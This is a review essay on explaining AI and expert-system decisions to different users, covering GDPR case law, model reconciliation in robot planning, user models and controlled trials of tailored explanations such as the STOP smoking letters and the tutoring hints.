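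The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about how much this required, and the EU Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

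The court therefore rejected something very like a full rule trace as an explanation for a customer. Its suggested alternative resembles the applicant's sentence about card debt, which answers the question "why a refusal and not an approval?" To address the conflict between applicants and lenders, the court also said that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

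None of this requires a model of the individual. Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, information is intelligible if an average member of the intended audience would understand it. This average member is again a stereotype, although the GDPR requires particular care with information for children. A well-written letter to all refused applicants, with each person's figures filled in, could meet this standard. Such a letter may still be hard to write, since *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports a large-scale experiment in which developers struggled to design meaningful explanations for end users.

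### Whether studies test the right people

An average member of the audience can be a useful standard only if somebody checks what such people understand. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database of research papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI, of which 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. They read the 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested explanations with people.

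The true share is probably much higher. The search missed any study whose title and abstract contained none of the phrases, and many of the 18,254 papers did not propose a way of explaining anything. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had tested with users. (They also state that none of the articles Miller and colleagues checked had included empirical testing, but Miller's table shows that four had.) Even one in five is low for a field that aims to make systems understandable to people.

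Thirteen of the 128 studies did not report how many people they tested, and many did not disclose the participants' expertise. Many used college students to test explanations intended for specialists such as doctors or pilots. Some simply asked participants whether they found the system explainable, yes or no.

Other reviews from 2025 looked only at studies that had involved people:

| Review | Studies | What they recorded or whom they tested |
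|---|---|---|
| *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* | 121 | 34 reported participants' knowledge of AI, and 57 their knowledge of the subject |
| *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* | 79 | 29 tested experts in the subject, 33 tested general users, and 17 tested both technical and non-technical users |
| *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* | 82 | 75 involved people with formal medical knowledge, and 8 involved people who drew on personal experience |

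Fewer than a third of the studies covered in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) recorded what their participants knew about AI, and fewer than half recorded what they knew about the subject. Without this information, a study's results can't show whether an explanation failed because it was bad or because it reached the wrong readers. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) uses broad groups, and its "general users" include both high-school students and people recruited online.

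The healthcare figures look better partly because Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) excluded 18 studies in which participants had no relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who judged predictions about breast cancer. The remaining studies mostly tested professionals, so they provide much less evidence about patients, who also need to understand decisions about their treatment.

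*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that unrecorded differences in participants' knowledge may explain many of the field's inconsistent results. It found that most studies measured expertise only by asking participants to rate themselves, as Wallis and Shortliffe's program did. It recommends repeating earlier experiments with different groups of people.

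### How the field remembers expert systems

Researchers in explainable AI still discuss expert systems, but they often overstate how easy those systems were to understand. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe the first AI systems as easily interpretable. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, call expert systems "inherently explainable" because they could display the rules they had used. Clancey's trouble in teaching students from MYCIN's rules suggests otherwise. Chari and colleagues do recognise that explanations based on traces typically took no account of the user's context.

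Mueller and colleagues cover much more of the earlier work, perhaps because Clancey was one of them. They describe Wallis and Shortliffe's ratings, and distinguish models of a type of user from models of an individual's goals, knowledge and history with the system. They also discuss GUMAC and list Kass and Finin's five features of an understandable explanation. But they credit Kass and Finin with developing a way to tailor explanations, although GUMAC only built user models. They also write that both the first and second generations of explanation systems generally ignored users' goals and knowledge, which contradicts their account of the second.

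These reviews continued to discuss individual user models while most of the field worked with roles. Chari and colleagues wanted explanations to be sensitive to a user's understanding, context and current needs. They recommended giving a system access to a stored version of the user's mental model, meaning the user's own idea of how things work. Researchers in automated planning had already begun to build systems that compared such a model with the system's own and explained the differences. They called this method model reconciliation.

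## Explaining the difference between the system's model and the user's, 2017–2026

A planning system works out a sequence of actions that will reach a goal, using a model of the task that sets out the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. Earlier planning systems mostly explained a plan by showing that it followed from their own model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues called this a "soliloquy" in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), because someone with a different idea of the task may follow every step and still think the plan is foolish.

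Model reconciliation makes the user model part of the definition of an explanation. The system looks for corrections to the user's model that would make the system's plan the best plan in that model too. Kass and Finin thought that a system could explain something without considering the user, though probably not well. In model reconciliation, however, a true statement can be an explanation for one person and not for another.

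### Corrections that make a plan the best one

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan does not work there, and let C\*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The system's own model is R, and π\* is the cheapest plan in it. The system's estimate of the user's model is H. An explanation is a set of corrections, E, and H + E is the user's model after the user has accepted them. The explanation is complete if

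C(π\*, H + E) = C\*(H + E)

Take an invented hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. It goes through the basement, which takes nine minutes, because the two shorter routes are closed. Ana and Ben both know how long each route takes, but each is wrong about one of the closures:

| | Robot's model | Ana's model | Ben's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor (4 minutes) | blocked | open | blocked |
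| Courtyard (6 minutes) | locked | locked | open |
| Basement (9 minutes) | open | open | open |
| Best plan | basement | main corridor | courtyard |
| Shortest sufficient explanation | none needed | "The main corridor is blocked" | "The courtyard is locked" |

In Ana's model, the robot's plan costs 9 and the best plan costs 4. Once she learns that the corridor is blocked, the best remaining plan also costs 9, so the explanation is complete. She already knows that the courtyard is locked, so telling her would not help, but Ben needs that fact.

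Someone who believed that both short routes were open would need both corrections. Hearing only about the corridor would reduce the difference between the robot's plan and the best one from five minutes to three. The 2017 paper counts this as an explanation, though an incomplete one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book on the approach, has a stricter requirement that the plan be the best one in the corrected model.

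Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest complete explanation "minimally complete". Such an explanation can stop working if the user later learns something else. Their example is a real robot, the Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A single tuck action does both. A user who knows about neither requirement will wonder why the robot tucks. The shortest explanation is that it can't move unless its arm is tucked. But if the user later finds out that the torso must be down too, the plan will seem to be missing a step, because the user doesn't know that tucking also lowers the torso.

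A monotonic explanation remains complete even if the user later discovers other differences between the two models. For the Fetch, the shortest such explanation is that the robot can move only with its torso lowered and that tucking its arm lowers the torso.

To find a minimally complete explanation, the system starts from the user's model and tries corrections until its plan is the best one. For a monotonic explanation, it starts from its own model and finds the largest set of differences it can safely leave uncorrected. Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems after deleting parts of the user's model at random. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, the shortest complete explanations had two or three corrections and the monotonic ones had three to five. In delivery problems with five differences, the shortest explanations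 needed four or all five corrections. The search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but 48 seconds to nearly two hours with ten.

The formula alone would allow the robot to persuade Ana by claiming that the corridor takes 20 minutes. Chakraborti and colleagues prevent this by requiring every correction to agree with the system's own model, and they note that a planner without this rule could deceive people. Kass and Finin's criteria didn't stop a system from arguing from whatever the user already believed. But requiring corrections to agree with the system's model can't protect users from the system's own mistakes. If the courtyard is open and the robot's information is out of date, the robot will replace Ben's true belief with a false one.

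### How people explained and judged robot plans

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their simulated search and rescue operation, rubble had opened some paths and closed others, so the robot's map differed from its human commander's.

In the first study, participants played the robot. Each saw both maps and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. The researchers excluded five people who had misunderstood the instructions, which left 22. They asked 12 of these to make sure that the plan was correct and the best one on the commander's updated map, and most of their explanations marked every difference between the maps. They asked the other ten to do the same with as little information as possible, and most of these explanations were minimally complete.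 So people could produce the kind of explanation recommended in the theory, but they did so mainly when asked to be brief.

Participants were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes, and some compared the plan's cost with that of a particular alternative. The algorithm instead compared the plan with every other possible plan.

In the second study, 27 participants played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they decided whether the robot's plan was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for seeing an explanation, with cash bonuses for high scores. When the plan was the robot's best, the program chose at random among three explanations: the shortest complete one, a list of all the differences, and a list of only those that concerned actions in the plan. People who asked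 for an explanation overwhelmingly reached the right answer, whichever kind they received.

This is good evidence that people can use corrections to a map. But the study had no group that judged the plans without access to explanations, and it does not show that the shortest explanation worked better than the full list. The researchers also supplied the participants' maps, so the program did not have to infer what each participant believed about the paths.

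A robot can avoid explaining by choosing a plan that the user already expects. In the second study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that were already the best on the participant's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, almost three times that of the robot's best plans.

Participants still asked for explanations of these expected plans about a third of the time, although according to the theory the plans needed none. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the requests partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of checking a plan. The method assumes that users can find the best plan as well as the planner can, so it can overlook people who have all the facts but haven't worked out what follows from them.

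*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) also questions whether an explanation needs an optimal plan. In hybrid systems, some quantities change in steps and others continuously, and no procedure can always find an optimal plan for them. An explanation's length is also an imperfect guide to its quality. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, cites research in which users valued some explanations more than others that were equivalent in theory.

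### When the user's model is unknown

The 2017 paper assumed that the system had the user's model, written in the same formal language as its own. This is a much stronger assumption than GUMAC made, since GUMAC had to collect its entries from conversation. A hospital robot would not usually know whether it was talking to Ana or Ben.

The system can give an explanation that holds for every model the user might have, which planning researchers call a conformant explanation. "The main corridor is blocked and the courtyard is locked" satisfies both Ana and Ben, though it gives each of them a few words they don't need. Such explanations closely resemble Sparck Jones's neutral replies. The system can also account for some beliefs being more probable than others. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) replaces the single user model with a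 probability distribution over what the user might believe.

A user's question can also help a system narrow down what the user's model might be. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, give the example of a Mars rover whose operator asks why it returns to base before sampling a rock instead of going straight there. The rover has a set of simplified versions of its own model, each of which leaves out different facts about its battery or storage. It discards every version in which the operator's route would fail, since the operator evidently thinks it would work. Then it looks for the smallest set of facts that rules out the route in all the remaining versions. In this example, it needs only the fact that it can't sample rock unless its battery is above 75%.

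This method needs only one question from the user, but it treats the user's model as a simplified version of the rover's. Like an overlay model, it can represent an operator who has never heard of the battery limit, but not one who thinks the limit is 30%.

A system can also learn which explanations work without representing the user's beliefs. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues argued in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) that covering a large set of possible models requires either many questions or a lot of information. They showed online workers a warehouse robot that made an unexpected detour to an inspection station. The workers saw explanatory messages one at a time, in random order, and marked which of the robot's movements still seemed inexplicable. A program learned from these answers to predict how each message would change people's judgements.

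The researchers recruited 45 workers and removed seven who had found nothing puzzling before any explanation. Using the other 38 workers' answers, the program averaged a score of 0.935 on data held back from training. It also found an explanation shorter than the formally minimal one. The full reason for the detour was that the box was fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection. The program predicted that the second fact would be enough, because people would then infer the first. Kass and Finin had wanted explanations to leave out steps that users could fill in, and this program learned from people's reactions which steps those were.

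The result depends on the workers being alike. The researchers gave them all the same background facts and a short test, and assumed that future users would resemble them, so the program had in effect learned a stereotype. They suggested learning a separate model for each group of users, which would bring back the problem of working out which group a new user belongs to. The method also doesn't require the messages to be true, as long as people accept the robot's behaviour after reading them. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledged the "rather troubling similarities" between generating useful explanations and generating lies.

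### Finding the difference by asking

The system can also discover the user's model through dialogue. *On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) describes a robot that has to put block B on block A, which is currently on top of B. The robot proposes four steps: take A off B, put A down, pick up B, and put it on A. The user replies that one step, putting B on A, is enough. The robot points out that it has to be holding B first. The user adds a step for picking up B, and the robot points out that B must have nothing on top of it. The user then accepts the robot's plan.

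The user's model still wrongly allows the robot to take a block off another block that it isn't resting on. The robot can't detect this mistake because it doesn't affect the plan. The mistake appears only in a later problem with three blocks, when the user proposes something impossible. Moore and Paris had met the same difficulty, that a user who asks nothing more may still have misunderstood.

Dung and Son assumed that both sides were truthful, used the same terms and communicated perfectly. They also wrote a program to simulate the user, which answered every proposal exactly according to its model.

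In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) let the user ask questions and make counterarguments. They wanted the user to understand the decision, but not necessarily agree with it. They proved that every finished dialogue succeeds, assuming that users adopt as many of the system's arguments as they need to and drop any earlier beliefs that conflict. TAILOR had made much the same assumption.

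A different method works without the user's model. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a user's question adds a constraint to the system's planning problem. If Ben asks why the robot doesn't go through the courtyard, the system can look for a plan in which it does, and report that none exists. This works well for people who have a specific alternative in mind, but is less helpful to someone who finds the plan odd and can't suggest a better one.

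In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) tested whether a program could keep track of a person's beliefs during an argument. Their program, Persona, assigns a probability to each set of beliefs the person might hold. In one example, eight sets each start at 0.125, and two of them agree with an argument the program has just made. If the person's response suggests a probability of 0.67 that they accept the argument, those two rise to 0.335 each and the other six fall to 0.055 each. Persona also learns how each person's stated confidence relates to such probabilities.

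The study had 200 participants, of whom 184 remained after checks. They argued with the program for up to five rounds about whether a fictional venue suited a company event, and ranked four views of the venue after each round. In rounds two to four, Persona predicted these rankings significantly better than a version that used the same confidence settings for everyone, but in round five the difference was not significant (p = 0.64). So adjusting to the individual made the user model somewhat more accurate. The experiment did not test whether a more accurate model led to better explanations.

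### Language models that locate the difference

Most of these methods need users to share the system's formal vocabulary, and all but a few assume that the system is right. Recent work uses language models to relax both constraints. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that when a person interrupts a robot, a language model should identify which fact is missing and whether the person or the robot lacks it. If the person lacks it, the robot supplies the fact and asks them to repeat it in their own words. Their answer could reveal some of the unspoken misunderstandings that earlier dialogue systems missed. The paper describes a planned test in which people and a robot prepare a dinner party, but it gives no results.

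*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. The system stores no model of the user. If the user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", the question implies that the user thinks the robot knows about such cups, can see this one and can pick it up. A language model matches the user's words to the robot's records and checks these assumptions. It might find that the robot knows what a green mug is but hasn't detected one in the room, and the system gives this as the explanation. The user can also object. If the robot reports that a drawer is already open and the user replies that it is closed, the robot can change its record.

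The researchers tested the explanations and the suggested remedies on 40 recorded situations, running each three times:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Explaining that the robot has not detected an object | 100% |
| Explaining that a requirement for an action is not met | 78.8% |
| Suggesting how to move so that the robot can see an object | 78.1% |

Many of the errors in the second task came from names that the language model misunderstood. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the model sometimes took for an Ikea bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual terms raised the score to 92.4%. A model given only the camera image and a general description of the robot, without the robot's records, did considerably worse on all three tasks.

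One of the researchers and a language model gave these scores, which measure whether the explanation was correct. Besch and colleagues left a study with users for later work. Their design comes close to Sparck Jones's advice to work from what people say, because it infers only the beliefs that a question implies. It would not detect that a user has never heard of a gripper unless the user asked about one.

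### Choosing examples by predicting what people will infer

Bayesian teaching applies a similar idea to explanations that consist of examples. Instead of searching for corrections, the system predicts what the user will conclude from each possible example. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the formula:

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

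Here Θ is what the system wants the user to understand, and x is an example it could show. P_L(Θ | x), the user model, is the probability that the user will infer Θ after seeing x. P(x) is the probability of choosing x before considering its effect on the user. The sum covers all possible examples, and P_T(x | Θ) is the resulting probability that the system will show x.

Suppose an image classifier identifies rising damp by how low the patch is on the wall. The system can show a tenant one of three photographs, all equally likely at the start, from which the tenant would work out the rule with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. These add up to 0.8, so the system shows the third photograph with a probability of 0.4/0.8, or 50%, and the first with a probability of 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. If a surveyor would work out the rule from any of the three, the system would be equally likely to show each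 one.

The user model can describe one person or people in general. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) is about the common mistake of expecting an AI system to classify things as one would oneself. In its experiments, people who saw no explanation predicted that the system's answers would match their own. Examples chosen by Bayesian teaching weakened this belief and made people's predictions more accurate. Such predictions are a more objective test of understanding than asking people whether an explanation satisfied them.

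The best kind of explanation also depended on what people already knew. Whole examples helped them predict the system's correct answers in unfamiliar cases. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the system's answer, were better for spotting its errors in familiar categories.

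## Tests of tailored explanations on people, 1995–2026

Kass and Finin claimed that varied users need individual user models, but for years hardly anyone tested this on people. In *Natural Language Processing and User Modeling*, Zukerman and Litman reviewed systems that used such models to generate or understand text and found that most were research prototypes. One group had evaluated its personalised medical explanations by showing them to health professionals.

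A fair test has to compare tailored explanations with a well-written standard one, and to measure satisfaction, understanding and behaviour separately. A tenant might like an explanation of damp without understanding it, or understand it and still leave the fan off to save electricity. Most experiments have measured only one or two of the three.

### What auditors and accountants wanted explained

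Some of the first controlled experiments compared types of explanation without tailoring any of them. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system offered a trace of its reasoning, a justification and an account of its strategy. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

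This supports Clancey and Swartout, who had argued that users need the reasons behind a rule as well as the rule. It does not show that different auditors need different explanations, since a designer could give all of them justifications. The auditors' acceptance of advice also does not show that they made good decisions. Ye and Johnson describe auditing as a field in which judgements are hard to check, so the auditors may have accepted advice they should have questioned.

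The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* also found that users' opinions of a system depended heavily on whether it justified its advice. Justifications even raised users' ratings of how easy the system was to use, although they did not make it any easier to use. People's ratings of one feature can evidently reflect their feelings about another, which is a reason to be careful with satisfaction scores.

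Other researchers recorded which explanations people chose. In *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, Mao and Benbasat (2000) asked people to think aloud while using a financial analysis system. People mostly requested explanations when something in the output looked odd and they had trouble understanding it. Novices and experienced professionals differed in how, and how much, they used explanations.

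In a later experiment with 146 insolvency professionals, junior staff made more use of definitions and of explanations the system offered while they were still entering information. Managers and partners preferred explanations that came after the recommendation and gave the reasons for it. This is good evidence that novices and experts want different explanations. But the system did not need a user model to provide them, because everyone chose from the same set.

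Leaving the choice to users works only if they make the effort. The dissertation found that having to press even one key could affect whether people looked at an explanation. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, therefore tested explanations that appeared automatically. They worried that junior accountants who relied on such systems would never learn to do the work themselves. In an earlier study, auditors from firms with restrictive systems did worse than others at identifying business risks when working without a system.

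Arnold and colleagues trained 67 novice accountants for three days on six re-enacted client cases. Their system changed the level of its explanations as the trainees gained experience. Some trainees received the explanations automatically, and others had to ask for them. By the end, those who received them automatically organised their knowledge of the subject more like experts than the others did. This is a more demanding test of understanding than asking people whether they felt informed. However, the researchers did not compare these explanations with automatic ones that stayed at one level, so the experiment shows that trainees benefited from not having to ask, but not whether matching the explanations to the trainee helped.

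Experts and novices may also respond differently to the same material. In *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, Nah and Benbasat (2004) found that experts using a system with explanations were more critical and more involved than novices when the decision fell within the experts' own field.

### When help for novices hinders experts

Kass and Finin had conceded that a knowledgeable user would probably understand an explanation written for a novice, and would lose only some time. Research on teaching suggests that the harm can be greater. Instruction that helps novices becomes less useful as learners gain knowledge, and can eventually make them learn less than they would without it, a pattern called the expertise reversal effect.

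Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Paul Chandler and John Sweller reviewed the evidence for this effect in 2003. In one line of experiments, inexperienced electrical trainees learned more from circuit diagrams with explanatory text written into them, while more experienced trainees learned more from the diagrams alone. The psychologists attribute this to how little new information people can hold in mind at once. In their account, a novice needs the text to understand the diagram, but a more experienced trainee uses up attention reading it and matching it to what they already know, which leaves less for learning something new.

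These experiments are some of the best evidence for tailoring explanations to what the reader knows, because they measured learning and no single version was best for both groups. They also weaken the case for giving everyone the novice's explanation. But they do not rule out a common text that readers can expand in stages, because a surveyor can leave a definition of "dew point" closed, while text written into a diagram is hard to ignore.

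*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) describes an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which an AI system suggested moves in a decision game. Explanations of the suggestions helped only the people who were not very good at the game.

### The smoking letters

The largest of these trials tested letters of advice, not explanations of a system's reasoning. STOP, a program developed at the University of Aberdeen, wrote letters encouraging people to give up smoking. *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial of the program on 2,553 smokers from six general practices in Aberdeen.

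All the smokers filled in a four-page questionnaire about their habits, their intentions and what they liked and disliked about smoking. STOP used the answers to sort the smokers into seven categories, from people who would not want to stop even if it were easy to people who planned to stop within a month and had strong reasons to do so. The category determined which topics the letter covered, and the individual answers determined much of the wording.

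Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, reproduce a letter to a smoker they call Heather Stewart. It shows her likes and dislikes about smoking on a pair of scales, which tip towards stopping. It reminds her that she once stopped for more than a month and that she expects support from her family, friends and workmates. It also addresses two worries from her questionnaire, that she smokes to cope with stress and that she would put on weight.

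The researchers produced the standard letter by running STOP on a blank questionnaire, which made it use its default text, and then tidied the result by hand. The letter listed common reasons for and against smoking and gave practical advice, such as delaying the first cigarette of the day by half an hour, choosing a day to stop and getting rid of ashtrays the day before. The comparison was demanding because the same experts had shaped the content of both letters.

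The researchers assigned each smoker at random to the tailored letter, the standard letter or a note thanking them for taking part. After six months, 154 people said that they had stopped. The researchers asked them for saliva samples, to test for traces of nicotine, and confirmed 89 of the claims:

| What the smoker received | Number of smokers | Confirmed as having stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 857 | 30 (3.5%) |
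| Standard letter | 846 | 37 (4.4%) |
| Thank-you note | 850 | 22 (2.6%) |

The tailored letter did no better than the standard one, and it may not have done worse, because the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the table runs from 2.7 percentage points in favour of the standard letter to 1.0 in favour of the tailored one. Lennox and colleagues planned the trial to detect a rise from 8% to 13%, not a difference of one point. One point would still matter in a mass mailing, since the standard letter itself did less than two points better than the thank-you note.

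In the follow-up survey, 64% of people who had received a tailored letter remembered it, compared with 46% for the standard letter, and 29% had kept it, compared with 19%. These memories were not fully reliable, since about a fifth of those who received only the thank-you note also "remembered" a letter about stopping. The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful or relevant they found their letters. If the experiment had measured only whether people noticed and kept the text, tailoring would have appeared to be a success.

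### Why the tailored letters did no better

Reiter and colleagues offer four possible reasons:

1. Tailoring cannot do much here, because what counts is hearing from one's doctor at all.
2. Tailoring could work, but needs to draw on far more than a multiple-choice questionnaire. In a pilot study, one single mother said that an earlier attempt had failed because of the stress of a child's tantrum.
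3. The questionnaire was adequate, but STOP used it badly, perhaps because it relied on the wrong theory of how people give up smoking.
4. The letters helped some groups, but the trial was too small to show it.

Reiter and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot show which of these is right, but some direct evidence supports the third. STOP followed a well-known theory in which people pass through stages of readiness, and only about a third of its letters gave practical advice on how to stop, whereas the standard letter gave such advice to everyone who received it. The most common complaint about the content of the tailored letters was that they included too little practical advice.

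If this was the problem, tailoring did harm by leaving things out. Kass and Finin wanted explanations to omit whatever the user did not need, but leaving out a paragraph the reader needs is a worse error than including one they can skip. Tailoring can also annoy people. One smoker found the letter patronising and replied that smoking impaired "my physical health — not my intelligence", though another carried it everywhere and looked at it when tempted.

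The evidence for the fourth reason comes from heavy smokers. Among those who had not quit, people who received the tailored letter were 76% more likely to have moved closer to deciding to quit than people who received only the thank-you note. They were also about 50% more likely to have done so than people who received the standard letter, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. This was one of several subgroups, and the result concerns people's intentions rather than their behaviour.

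Trials elsewhere had mixed results. Lennox and colleagues found no effect of tailoring in three of eight sound studies of tailored advice on smoking. The other five showed an effect, but all relied on smokers' own reports that they had stopped, and some combined the tailored text with nicotine replacement or repeated it over several rounds. In a later trial, 20% of smokers who were sent a series of tailored letters reported six months without smoking, compared with 12% of those who were sent standard printed materials. That trial also relied on self-reports. Several letters, each responding to the last set of answers, may have an effect that a single letter cannot.

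STOP's developers published their disappointing results for other AI researchers in *Lessons from a failure* (2003), where they pointed out that very few AI papers report negative results. If other researchers left their failures unpublished, the published record makes tailoring look more effective than it is.

### Fitting an argument to what a buyer values

Johanna Moore, who had worked on PEA's explanatory dialogues, later ran one of the experiments that Cawsey had asked for. Carenini and Moore (2001), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring*, tested a program that argued for houses on the market. Its user model contained a person's preferences in numerical form. The value of a house, *e*, to that person is

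v(e) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Each x is a fact about the house, such as its distance from work. Each v turns that fact into a score from 0 to 1 according to the buyer's taste, and each w is the weight the buyer gives it. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose a house scores 0.6 for location and 0.9 for quality. A buyer who weights location at 0.7 and quality at 0.3 would value it at 0.69, while a buyer with the opposite weights would value it at 0.81. The program also used the weights to decide which points were strong enough to mention, in what order and with what adjectives. For one real user, it began with a house's location and called its quality "good". For another, it began with the quality of the same house, called it "excellent" and mentioned the Victorian style, which this user liked best.

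Carenini and Moore first measured the preferences of 30 people with an online questionnaire. Each person then explored a collection of houses and listed their four favourites. The program then invented a new house to suit that person and put it on the market. Ten people read an argument for the house based on their own preferences, ten read an argument written for an average buyer who cared equally about everything, and ten were told only that the house was available. Everyone could see all the facts about the house on the screen.

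At the end, people rated the new house and the houses on their list. The researchers calculated how far the rating of the new house was above the average for the list, in standard deviations. For example, someone who gave the new house 7 and whose list scored 8, 7, 7 and 5 would get about 0.2. The averages were:

- **Tailored argument:** 0.88
- **Argument for an average buyer:** 0.33
- **No argument:** 0.25

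The tailored argument did significantly better than the general one (p = 0.04), but the general argument was not significantly better than none. The groups did not differ significantly on any other measure the researchers analysed, including people's confidence in their choice and their opinion of the argument's quality.

This is a modest success for tailoring. Each group had only ten people, and an argument written for somebody who cares equally about parks, crime and porches is a weaker comparison than STOP's standard letter. The experiment also measured persuasion, which was probably in the readers' interest because the program had designed each house to suit its reader. Nobody tested whether a tailored argument would have been just as persuasive for an unsuitable house.

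Carenini and Moore gave a fuller and more cautious account in *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments* (2006). They wrote that their experiment had "only marginally confirmed" the benefit of tailoring, although independent tests by other researchers had since provided further support. There was clearer evidence that conciseness affected an argument's success. A designer can make a text concise for everyone, but this program used the reader's preferences to determine which points it could leave out.

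### Students who ignore explanations

Researchers at the University of British Columbia have tested tailoring explanations to personality. Their tutoring program teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, which require choosing values that obey a set of rules, such as colours for a map on which no neighbouring countries match. The program tracks how students work and gives them hints. Each hint has a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?", which leads to six pages explaining how the program chose it.

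In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), Conati, Barral and colleagues examined which students benefited from these pages. Bahel and colleagues, who continued the work, reported that students who scored low on conscientiousness learned more when the hints came with explanations, while highly conscientious students learned more without them. Students with a low "need for cognition", who do not much enjoy mental effort, paid less attention to the explanations than others.

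The result for conscientiousness resembles the expertise reversal effect, since what helped one group hindered another. It would justify a user model if it held up. However, a thesis about the same tutoring program, *Toward XAI for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2020), reports an exploratory study in which curiosity and agreeableness mattered instead. When researchers test many traits on a modest number of students, some traits are likely to appear to matter by chance, and different ones in each study.

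Bahel and colleagues designed a version for students who were low in both conscientiousness and need for cognition, since they seemed to need the explanations most and read them least. The content stayed the same. The first page opened automatically beside the hint, and a message encouraged students to keep reading if they tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds. The researchers selected 39 students with both traits and gave some of them this version and the rest the original. They then excluded three who had received no hints, and left a few others out of particular measures:

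| | Original version | Personalised version |
|---|---|---|
| Read beyond the first page | 3 of 16 | 14 of 20 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Average learning, as a share of the possible improvement in test score | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The students with the personalised version learned much more and reported understanding the hints better. They also tended to rate the explanations as more confusing and distracting than the other group did, although these differences were not statistically significant. A designer who relied on those ratings might have chosen the version that taught less.

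There are reasons to wait for a replication. The difference in learning was nearly three standard deviations, extraordinarily large for a change in how a few pages appear on a screen. More reading also did not always go with more learning, since the two students in the original group who spent the longest on the later pages learned very little.

The experiment also cannot show that personalisation was responsible. Every student had the traits the new version was meant for, so opening the page automatically for everyone might have worked just as well. Nine students with the original version never opened an explanation, and three of them said they had not noticed the button. A more visible button would have helped those three whatever their personality. The argument against opening the page for everyone rests on the earlier finding that explanations held back highly conscientious students.

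The message urging students to stay had little effect. Seven of the ten students who saw it dismissed it, and four of those seven had spent more than 27 seconds on an explanation earlier in the session. The program had no record that they knew the material, so a simple overlay model would have been more useful here than a measure of personality.

### How much detail people prefer

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested whether simpler explanations are a safe choice for a general audience. They used a system that draws logical conclusions about events such as illegal fishing, fog and heatwaves, and shortened its reasoning traces in up to three steps. The first step removed trivial logic and repetition, the second removed the rules that connect the facts to the conclusion, and the third removed background knowledge.

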